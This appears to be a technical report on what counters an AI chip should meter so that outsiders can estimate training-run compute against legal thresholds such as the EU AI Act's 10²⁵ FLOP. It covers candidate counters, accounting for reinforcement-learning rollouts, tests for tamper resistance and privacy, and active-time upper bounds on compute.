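# Choosing what AI chips should meter to reveal training-run size

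## What a compute meter on an AI chip is for

A compute meter is a set of counters inside an AI chip, and the logic that reads and stores them, from which an outside party could estimate how much computation a customer has run on the chip. No chip maker offers one that a regulator or a treaty partner could rely on. Interest in compute meters comes from AI governance, where laws and proposed agreements increasingly depend on a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the binary equivalent of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second.

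### Why training compute, and whose number it is

Regulators would rather set duties by what a model can do, but they need a criterion that applies before anyone has tested the model. Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the evidence for using it, which is that a neural network's performance follows a power law in the compute, data and parameters that go into it. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade.

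Chips are also easier to control than datasets or algorithms, which anyone can copy and send abroad, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the advanced ones. According to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists computing power among the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

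The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers supply that figure themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reporting and have no independent technical means of checking it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the figure is accurate, whether the developer disclosed every relevant run, or whether the developer stayed under a threshold through a workaround such as distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an older and larger one. A meter would help with accuracy and undisclosed runs, but it would do little about distillation, because the new model's own training compute really is small.

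Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and Ansari rates such records as usable evidence today. But each provider has records only of its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no provider. A meter built into the chip would be present in whichever data centre the chip was used.

### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA's GPUs are the main example here because their documentation is public and detailed. Each of these GPUs contains a hundred or more near-identical blocks called streaming multiprocessors, which have two kinds of arithmetic unit. Tensor cores multiply small matrices, performing many multiplications and additions per instruction, and do most of the arithmetic in training.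 Scalar units, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, work on single numbers.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor. It consists of stacks of memory chips that hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results. Links carry data away from the chip. On NVIDIA hardware, NVLink connects GPUs to one another at high speed, and PCIe connects them to the host computer. Traffic to other servers usually leaves through a separate network card. A power sensor on the board measures how much electricity all of this uses.

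A counter is a hardware register that keeps a running total of one kind of event, such as clock cycles in which a unit was busy, bytes that crossed a link, or joules consumed. Reading it twice and subtracting gives how many occurred in between. It doesn't record what the data was or which program caused the events.

To convert such readings into training compute, one needs to know the chip's peak throughput, which is the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. Peak throughput is generally higher for 8-bit numbers than for 16-bit ones. The example in the following sections is a cluster of 20,480 chips running for 90 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Together, the chips have a peak of about 2.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

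No training run sustains its peak. The usual measure of the shortfall is model FLOP utilization:

MFU = (model FLOP per second) ÷ (peak throughput in FLOP/s)

Model FLOP are the operations that the model's mathematics requires, however the hardware carries them out. If one chip in the example cluster performs 400 trillion of them per second, its MFU is 400 ÷ 989, or about 40%. The rest of the capacity goes to waiting for memory or other chips, to faults, and to work that the mathematics does not strictly need, such as recomputing a result that would have taken too much memory to store. A hardware count would include these repeated operations because the chip executes them, but MFU leaves them out. No counter measures MFU directly, because calculating it requires knowledge of the model.

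### One training step

Training repeats a single cycle, the training step, a very large number of times. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its share of a batch of examples through the network layer by layer, multiplying the incoming numbers by the weights. These are matrix multiplications, so a counter of tensor-core cycles climbs quickly. The scalar units handle smaller operations between these multiplications, such as rescaling a layer's output. The chip writes many of the intermediate results, called activations, to HBM for later use, and a memory counter records the traffic.

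The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. It does roughly two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so it takes about twice the arithmetic, again mostly on the tensor cores.

Chips that worked on different examples hold different gradients, which they must average before the weights can change. Exchanging these gradients sends a burst of bytes over the links. The tensor cores sit idle if the exchange runs by itself, so good training software starts sending the first gradients while the backward pass is still computing the rest. When a developer splits one model across several chips, activations also cross the links during the forward and backward passes, so the link counters rarely stop rising.

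The weight update comes last. For each weight, the chip reads the gradient, usually along with some running averages from earlier steps, then adjusts the weight slightly and writes it back. This takes a lot of reading and writing but little arithmetic, all of it on single numbers, so memory traffic rises while the tensor cores are almost idle.

Two candidates, active time and energy, accumulate during every phase of a training step. Active time counts whenever any part of the chip has work. Energy accumulates at different rates in different phases, and slowly even when the chip is idle.

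NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a documentation page for its data-centre monitoring software, shows how far apart different readings of the same workload can be. It includes a test in which an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, runs only 16-bit matrix multiplications for ten seconds, at about 253 TFLOP/s. Once the load has settled, the compute engines register as active about 97% of the time and the tensor cores about 93%, while memory activity stays at 0.000. A real training step would never produce these readings, but a meter that counted only memory traffic would have recorded none of the work in this test.

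### What current chips expose

The chips already measure quantities that a meter could use. By default, the monitoring software reports each quantity once a second, averaged over that interval, and it can report up to ten times a second. NVIDIA describes the purpose as operational, to find GPUs in a cluster that are underused or behaving differently from the others. The following table compares the candidate quantities with the readings operators can get today.

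| Candidate for metering | Where the events occur | What NVIDIA's monitoring software reports |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | All compute engines | Share of time in which any part of the engines was busy |
| Executed operations | Tensor cores and scalar units | No total; only the share of cycles in which each type of unit was active |
| Tensor-core cycles | Tensor cores | Share of cycles active, also split by number format |
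| Memory traffic | Interface to the HBM | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from memory |
| Interconnect bytes | NVLink and PCIe | Bytes sent and bytes received, for each |
| Energy | Power sensor | Watts, and millijoules since the driver last reloaded |

According to Ansari, a 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance says that NVIDIA's H100 GPU has on-device counters for FLOP, instructions, link bandwidth, memory accesses and power. But NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists everything the company's fleet-monitoring service collects and why, includes no count of operations. Both may be right, since NVIDIA's tools for software developers give more detail than routine monitoring does. A meter built from the routine readings, though, would have to infer the number of operations from the chip's activity.

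None of this is good enough for governance, mainly because the operator controls it. Reading the counters takes administrator rights, which the operator has and a verifier does not. One command pauses collection on a whole server, after which the software returns blanks. Reloading the driver resets the energy total. On some GPUs certain counters cannot run together, so the software alternates between them and estimates the missing values. NVIDIA's profiling page also defines the NVLink byte count as excluding protocol headers (the addressing data that travels with each packet), while its data-collection page defines the same field as including them. An engineer looking for a bottleneck can tolerate that inconsistency, but a verifier comparing a total with a legal limit would need to know which definition is correct.

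O'Gara and colleagues point out that the designers of existing meters and counters had other adversaries in mind, and that using these components for governance would make them much more attractive targets. They want rigorous testing first, including of the path a reading takes from the counter to whatever signs and reports it, since a sound counter is no use if someone can alter the reading on the way.

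### Designs for a meter that others could trust

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms by how close they are to use, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He rates on-chip compute metering at the third point, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He rates physical inspection of data centres and coarse monitoring of their power use as deployable now. He also argues that the mechanisms an international treaty would most need are the least mature, and metering is one of his main examples.

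He distinguishes three architectures. One, from James Petrie's design for chip off-switches, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and disables the logic it guards when the allowance runs out. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but the blocks are exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

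The alternative is to do the whole job in one guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer that monitors the accelerator from inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This design is called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through such a processor would slow the chip.

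The cheapest option is to repurpose the counters that GPUs already have. Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined adversary, because chip makers designed those counters for debugging and firmware can access them. He suggests using them for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and keeping the enclosed processor for international verification. That division seems sensible, though a domestic developer close to a threshold also has a motive to cheat.

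All three architectures are mainly answers to the question of how to protect a reading. What to read is a separate choice, and the FlexHEG literature leaves it fairly open. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, already had performance counters among the possible inputs to what it called a compliance processor. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out five sources of data:

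- The contents of the accelerator's memory, which would let a checker test claims about a model's architecture and take snapshots for a later audit.
- The instructions sent to the accelerator, which reveal the character of the work, provided one trusts the chip to execute what it receives.
- Network traffic between accelerators, which bears on the computation as a whole and on how the cluster is wired.
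- Hardware performance counters, for FLOP counts, memory access patterns and use of the links.
- Power consumption, which is hard to falsify without physically altering the hardware. A FlexHEG prototype already uses high-resolution power measurements.

Memory contents and instructions expose the customer's work itself, which goes well beyond metering. The candidates for a meter are quantities from the other three sources, such as how many bytes crossed a link, but not the content of those bytes. Petrie and Aarne prefer sources that stay the same across different makes of accelerator, and recommend using several at once so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

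They estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier training, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment. A designer who chooses a quantity now is therefore choosing mostly for the chips of the 2030s, whose arithmetic units and number formats nobody can specify yet. Firmware updates would be quicker, since GPUs already contain small programmable processors with wide access to the rest of the chip, but only the manufacturer can sign them.

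Recent moves by industry and government focus more on where chips are than on what they compute. In December 2025 NVIDIA described its fleet-monitoring software as an optional service and stressed that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. According to NVIDIA's launch post, its open-source agent runs on the customer's server and sends readings to NVIDIA, and on the two newest GPU generations it can also prove cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and its firmware unaltered. The post describes no comparable protection for the utilization readings.

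According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA will now require neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install the service, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The stated aim is to verify the identity and location of hardware during export-control inspections, with no mention of measuring computation. The draft US Chip Security Act would postpone any telemetry requirement until after a feasibility study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

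## Fixing the quantity to be estimated and the tests a counter must pass

A counter's accuracy depends on what it is meant to estimate. Suppose a developer's chips execute 8 × 10²⁵ operations while training a model, and a quarter of those only repeat earlier work to save memory. A reading of 8 × 10²⁵ is correct if the law counts everything the chips did, but a third too high if it counts only what the model's mathematics required. The designer therefore needs to decide what to estimate before choosing a counter, and the first place to look is the rules that already set thresholds.

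### What the rules count

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated wording of July 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Service Desk's *Recital 111* says this total includes all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is initial training on a very large body of data, synthetic data is model-written material used for training, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data.

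The European Commission (2025) filled in the details in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, including the discarded ones. Failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not count, and neither does exploratory research that helps only through what the staff learned from it. The annex also excludes evaluations, the training of any parent model used in distillation, and the recomputation of activations to save memory.

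Some of these distinctions leave no physical trace. A rejected sample and the output of a failed experiment come from the same kind of forward pass on the same kind of chip. They differ only in whether the developer kept something else from the same effort.

It also matters who does the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. A verifier applying that rule needs to know the compute used for both the modification and the original training, which may have run on another company's chips.

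California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, in identical wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Neither definition mentions synthetic data, failed runs or recomputation.

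New York's governor signed the new text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the version it replaced, whose definition also required more than $100 million in compute costs and covered models distilled from a frontier model. That version would have been harder to meter, because no counter on a chip could establish what the compute cost or whether a model was distilled.

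| | EU AI Act with the Commission's guidelines | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named in the annex, but within its general rule | Counts |
| Synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
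| Failed runs | Failed data-generation experiments and exploratory research do not count | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The gaps in the right-hand column leave room for dispute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends leaving out recomputation and discarded branches of a model. Published estimates do little to settle the matter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, found no agreed standard for measuring training compute and noted that estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, a narrower scope than any of the three laws uses.

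The thresholds may also change. The Commission can amend the EU figure, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the state's definitions. Since chips stay in service for years, the meter should not have a threshold built in. It should report a quantity that someone else can compare with the legal threshold at the time.

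### Model FLOP and the reference cluster

The Commission accepts any method of estimation that meets its error margin, and describes two. The architecture-based approach starts from the model, and for many language models it reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model trains on. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The forward pass uses two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses twice as many, which adds four.

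The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, so counting all of them would overstate the compute. The formula also ignores attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The guidelines allow this omission when the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of input tokens. As written, that condition excludes almost nothing, because a twelfth of a 128,000-token input is about 10,700 and large models have billions of parameters. The usual derivation compares the input length with the width of the network's layers, which is far smaller than the parameter count. A verifier should therefore add attention separately when a developer trains on very long texts.

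The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput of one chip and U the average utilization. An outsider might be able to establish the first three, but the figure for utilization usually comes from the developer. For two models in its worked examples, the Commission knew only the chip-hours and the type of chip, so it assumed a utilization of 50%.

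A meter could replace that assumption with a measurement, provided everyone agrees on what utilization means. The annex uses only the term "GPU utilisation". If U is MFU, the formula gives model FLOP, but if U is the share of peak throughput that the chip actually delivers, it gives executed operations, including the recomputation that the annex excludes.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the example cluster (from here on, the reference cluster) spends its 90 days training a dense model of 400 billion parameters on 26 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) = 6.24 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, which is 39.6% of what the cluster could do at peak. Rounding the utilization to 40% gives the slightly higher figure in the table.

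| Reference cluster | |
|---|---|
| Chips | 20,480 |
| Peak throughput per chip, 16-bit | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Duration | 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds |
| Operations at peak over 90 days | 1.57 × 10²⁶ |
| Model | Dense, 400 billion parameters |
| Training data | 26 trillion tokens |
| Model FLOP | About 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| MFU | 40% |
| Model FLOP per chip | About 3.1 × 10²¹ |

This run is about six times the EU threshold and well below the American one. If the developer recomputes all the activations, the chips run the forward pass twice. That makes eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so the cluster executes about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations to do the same 6.3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP. Padding (filler that makes short inputs fit a fixed size) and steps repeated after a crash widen the gap between the two counts.

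A chip can count executed operations, but model FLOP is the better target. It matches the EU's treatment of recomputation, and two developers who train the same model on the same data get the same figure even if one has less memory. However, converting executed operations into model FLOP requires information about the software, which comes from the developer. Where the law excludes recomputation, the developer has a reason to exaggerate it. For example, if chips executed 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a false claim that a quarter of them were recomputation would reduce the model FLOP figure to 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the EU threshold.

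### The reinforcement-learning problem

Reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes after pre-training, makes the target harder to define. The model writes answers, called rollouts, to a set of tasks, and a program or a second model (the reward model) scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing rollouts takes only forward passes, which chips also run when a model answers customers, a use known as inference.

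Generation accounts for a modest share of the operations in RL and most of the time. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) estimates RL at eight operations per parameter and rollout token, two to generate the token and six to train on it once, so that generation is a quarter of the total. The measurements of time look very different:

- *SRT* (2026) found that generation took 65% of training time on average across four RL algorithms, using a small model of 1.5 billion parameters.
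- *SortedRL* (2026) puts it at up to 70% of the computational resources when answers can run to 16,000 tokens.
- *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% of RL time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at the same maximum length, and over 95% once answers could reach 32,000 tokens or more.

Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time. For each new token the chip must read the weights from memory again, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Answers also vary in length, and the weight update cannot start until the longest one is complete. *History Rhymes* recorded a step in which the first GPU to finish then sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

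If generation is a quarter of the operations and 91% of the time, the chips perform operations about thirty times more slowly while generating than while updating the weights. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two studies. Still, RL is nearly all generation when measured by time but mostly weight updates when measured by operations, so the choice of counter changes what kind of work it appears to be.

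Even the one-quarter share depends on the method. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) adds the compute for running a reward model over every rollout token. If the reward model is as large as the model in training, this adds two operations per parameter and token, and forward-only work rises to 40% of the total. A developer who generates ten answers for each one used in training uses 20 operations on generation for every 6 on updating, so generation is 77% of the two combined. These figures describe only the RL stage and don't show how large it is relative to pre-training.

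Whether a law applies to a model can depend on whether the compute used to generate rollouts is counted. Suppose the developer of the reference model follows pre-training with RL on 12 trillion rollout tokens, a deliberately large amount. The RL updates bring the total to about 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold, and generating the rollouts raises it to 1.01 × 10²⁶, just above. California and New York count compute for reinforcement learning, which presumably includes generating rollouts. In the EU, rollouts fit the description of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, so generating them should count there too, including any the developer discards. The quantity a meter estimates should therefore include generation.

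But an operation count alone cannot distinguish generation from recomputation. Pre-training with full recomputation and RL with a single update per rollout both take two forward passes and one backward pass per token, or eight operations per parameter. The EU guidelines exclude the extra forward pass in pre-training, where it is recomputation, and, on the reading above, include it in RL, where it is generation.

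The boundary between training and inference is no clearer. A model may write an answer for a customer in March, and its developer may add that answer to a private training set in June. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the forward passes that produced the answer would then count toward training compute, although no meter reading could have shown this in March.

### From a chip's reading to a training run

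A chip can report only its own work, and the reading doesn't show which training run that work belonged to. In the reference cluster, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ model FLOP, or 0.03% of the EU threshold. To estimate the run's total, the verifier must find out which chips worked on it and what else they did during the 90 days. Job-scheduling records contain this information, but the operator controls them. Definitions that count cumulative compute make this harder, because fine-tuning may happen a year later on chips rented from another company.

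The total compute of all the chips in a cluster is an upper limit on the size of any one training run inside it. That may be enough to show that a small cluster had no run above a threshold, but it can't show that a large cluster had one. The reference cluster could spend its 90 days training ten separate models with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. All ten would fall below the EU threshold, although the cluster's total would be about six times the threshold.

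Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research service, discuss how to verify declared runs and look for undeclared ones. For a declared run, the verifier can compare the developer's figure with the sum of the readings. To look for undeclared runs, the verifier can subtract all declared work from the cluster's total and ask what explains the remainder.

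The second task needs a more accurate meter. An error of 30% on the reference run is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide the training of another model above the EU threshold. Ruling out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP alongside the declared one would require an error below about 16%.

### Three tests for a counter

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that training compute suits regulation partly because it is easy to quantify, hard to reduce without weakening the model, and possible for outsiders to check without access to proprietary details. California's SB 53 similarly requires its annual review to aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A counter of bytes or joules does not automatically share these properties of training compute, so each candidate needs testing for its correlation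 with training compute, its resistance to falsification and what it discloses about the customer.

A test of correlation would run many known training jobs on metered chips, varying the model, the software and the number of chips, and compare each reading with the model FLOP calculated from the architecture. The verifier's estimate takes a simple form:

estimated compute = k × reading

where k is the number of model FLOP per unit on the counter. An ordinary correlation coefficient would flatter nearly every candidate, because long runs accumulate more of everything. What matters is how much k varies between jobs, since the verifier has to choose a value without knowing the job in detail.

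The test can take its tolerance from the EU guidelines, which require providers' estimates to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This allows a report of anything between 77% and 143% of the true value. A meter with one fixed k can meet that standard only if the true k varies by a factor of less than about 1.9 between the most and least favourable jobs. The Frontier Model Forum's brief gives a stricter figure of 5%, but for the combined effect of simplifications in the calculation, such as ignoring small layers. The test should also report overestimates and underestimates separately, because overestimates burden innocent developers and underestimates let large runs go unnoticed.

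To resist falsification, the reading must be secure on its way from the counter to the verifier, which depends far more on locks, keys and enclosures than on the quantity counted. It must also be hard to lower without touching the meter, and this depends heavily on the quantity, because a developer may be able to rearrange the work so that a properly working counter reads low. Heim's point about circumvention covers developers who lower their training compute, because they end up with a weaker model, but not those who lower only the reading.

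An adversarial exercise can test this. The testers fix the model, the data and the quality the finished model must reach, then ask skilled engineers to make the reading as low as they can. The testers record how far the reading falls and how much extra chip-time the reduction requires. A counter is nearly worthless against a determined developer if engineers can halve its reading with 5% more chip-time. Most developers would find it cheaper to comply if halving the reading doubled the chip-time. The engineers should also try to disguise training as inference, since a verifier who excludes customer-serving workloads would then miss the run.

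The third test measures how much private information a meter's record reveals. Heim notes that cloud providers can monitor aggregate compute use without access to a model's architecture or training data, but a meter's record may be much more detailed. The testers would give analysts the record of an unknown job and ask them to infer facts that the customer would want to keep private, such as the model's size, its number format or the date a run failed. A second group would answer the same questions from public information alone, and the difference between the groups' scores would measure how much the record discloses.

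The size of the record limits how much it can disclose. A single 64-bit total per chip for the whole 90 days discloses at most 64 bits of information. One 64-bit reading per second over the same period produces about 500 million bits per chip, and although most of those bits would be repetitive, they could reveal the timing of individual training steps.

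## Bounding a run by peak throughput and active time

The simplest compute meter is a clock that runs whenever the chip has work. It counts no operations, only the seconds in which the chip could have been performing them. The verifier supplies the rest:

bound = N × H × T

N is the number of chips, H is the peak throughput of one chip, and T is the average active time per chip in seconds. The bound is the European Commission's hardware-based formula with utilization set to 100% and duration limited to active time, so the verifier doesn't need a utilization figure from the developer.

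The result is an upper bound on training compute. A chip cannot exceed its peak while it is active and executes nothing while it is inactive, so the executed operations must be at or below N × H × T. The model FLOP are lower still, because the chips have to carry out the model's mathematics at least once. (Rare algorithms that multiply matrices in fewer steps than the standard count are an exception.)

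A chip's peak throughput follows from its design. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate it for the H100 in an NVIDIA paper, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*. The H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, each of which can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its tensor cores, which run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989.4 TFLOP/s, which matches the peak of the chips in the reference cluster.

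Over the full 90 days, the bound for the reference cluster is 1.57 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips are active 90% of the time, it falls to 1.42 × 10²⁶. The run uses only 6.3 × 10²⁵ model FLOP, so even the tighter bound is 2.25 times too high, and it exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold of California and New York although the run does not. Counting active time instead of calendar time lowers the bound by only 10% here because a cluster is rarely idle in the middle of a training run. It would make a bigger difference for chips that sit idle for weeks.

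Developers usually state the product of chips and time in chip-hours (or GPU-hours), where one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The reference chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in one chip-hour. The reference run takes 44 million chip-hours by calendar time, or 40 million counting only active time.

### What "GPU utilization" measures

NVIDIA's tools already give operators a measure close to active time, called GPU utilization. The *nvmlUtilization_t* page of NVIDIA's management library documentation defines it as the percentage of a sample period during which one or more kernels (programs running on the GPU) were executing. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

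GPU utilization reads 100% if a single kernel runs for the whole sample period, even if that kernel uses only one of the 132 multiprocessors or spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The routines that exchange gradients between chips are also kernels, so a chip waiting for other chips can register as fully used. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that when memory is the bottleneck, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops. Memory is often the bottleneck in the generation phase of reinforcement learning.

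Training a recommender model can involve very little arithmetic, because much of the time goes to looking up stored values. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% while training one on six A800 GPUs. The measurement includes data-loading time, so the chips may have been inactive for part of it. If they were active throughout, the bound would be 70 times the model FLOP.

This broad definition of activity is the safe choice for an upper bound because it includes every second in which arithmetic could have happened. Tensor pipe activity counts only the cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions, and it tracks the arithmetic much more closely. A meter would also need to accumulate active time in a counter, because a series of percentages loses time whenever a sample is missing.

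### How loose the bound is

The gap between the bound and the true figure depends on how efficiently the software uses the chips. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) works with the calendar version of the bound under the name "peak-equivalent hardware compute", and writes it as:

bound = model FLOP ÷ (MFU × goodput)

Goodput is the share of a run's duration spent on training steps that contribute to the final model. The rest goes to restarts and work lost in crashes.

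MFU varies widely between training reports from 2025 and 2026. The highest values here come from small clusters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used 128 H100s and *Neurograf v1* (2026) used only four, though the smallest and largest Neurograf models had much lower MFU than the others in the family. Small models don't always reach high MFU, as *Mecellem Models* (2026) shows for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

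Mixture-of-experts models tend to reach a lower share of peak throughput, because the chips must store and move many parameters that any one token does not use. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared models matched by size and length of training, and found that those with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as those with one. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, reported higher rates using software designed for such models, but these were the best rates they observed, in tests that assigned tokens to experts at random. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, covers a much larger production run.

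| Training jobs | Chips | MFU | Bound ÷ model FLOP, before lost time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100 | 56% | 1.8 |
| *Neurograf v1*, mid-sized models | 4 H100 | 48–52% | 1.9–2.1 |
| Tao and colleagues | 16–512 B300 | 31–40% | 2.5–3.3 |
| *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, 1 expert | H100 | 36% | 2.8 |
| The same, 32 experts | H100 | 22% | 4.5 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, mean of 608 jobs | 8–5,888 H100 | 25% | 4.0 |
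| *Mecellem Models* | H100 | 19–21% | 4.8–5.3 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training | 6,144 GB300 | 18% | 5.6 |
| The same, later training on very long texts | GB300 | 7.7% | 13 |

Some of the spread comes from scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises aiming for more than 40%, but explains that larger models must be split across more chips, which then spend time communicating or waiting for one another. Software matters at least as much. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that one training framework's best configuration could run up to three times slower than another's on the same workload and hardware. Memory is also a factor. When Tao and colleagues recomputed every block of a model to save memory, each unit of useful work took 26.5% longer.

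The published values are not fully comparable or always correct. Tao and colleagues divide by the 16-bit peak even for runs that do much of their arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. Their 1.2-trillion-parameter model reaches 38% on that basis, but would reach about 19% against a peak twice as high. Pedersen and colleagues investigated a job with a reported value of 54% and found that the training framework had miscounted the model's operations. The corrected value was 18%.

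For example, Reflection's pre-training run took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, or 3.2 million chip-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip, which gives a bound of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model has 23.4 billion active parameters (P) and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (D), so the formula 6 × P × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The bound is nearly eight times too high and would place the run well above the EU threshold, though it used only a third of that amount.

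Lost time explains only a small part of the discrepancy. Goodput was 77%, so even if active time had excluded all unproductive time, the bound would have been about 2.0 × 10²⁵, still six times too high. The low MFU explains most of the rest. The reinforcement learning that followed used around 10,500 chips for about four weeks, which gives a further bound of 5.7 × 10²⁵ if they all ran throughout. Roughly four in five of those chips were generating answers, which keeps a chip active while it does relatively little arithmetic.

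A verifier cannot estimate training compute from active time to within the EU's tolerance without other evidence of efficiency. Scaling the bound down by a typical MFU would work only if MFU varied between jobs by less than the factor of about 1.9 that the tolerance allows. In the table, MFU varies by a factor of three between pre-training runs alone, and by a factor of seven once training on very long texts is included.

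### What the bound can settle

The bound is most useful for clearing clusters that are too small to reach a legal threshold. The table below gives the chip-hours needed to reach each threshold and the number of chips that would have to run continuously at peak throughput to supply them.

| Chips of 989 TFLOP/s | EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | California and New York, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours at 16-bit peak | 2.8 million | 28 million |
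| Chips needed for 90 days | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Chips needed for a year | 320 | 3,200 |
| Chips needed for a year at 8-bit peak | 160 | 1,600 |

A company with 1,000 of these chips cannot have trained a model above the American threshold within a year. A verifier can conclude this without knowing anything about the model, the data or the code. A study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends hardware-based estimates as a "natural ceiling check" on figures calculated from a model's architecture, because such estimates typically capture all computation, however it is classified.

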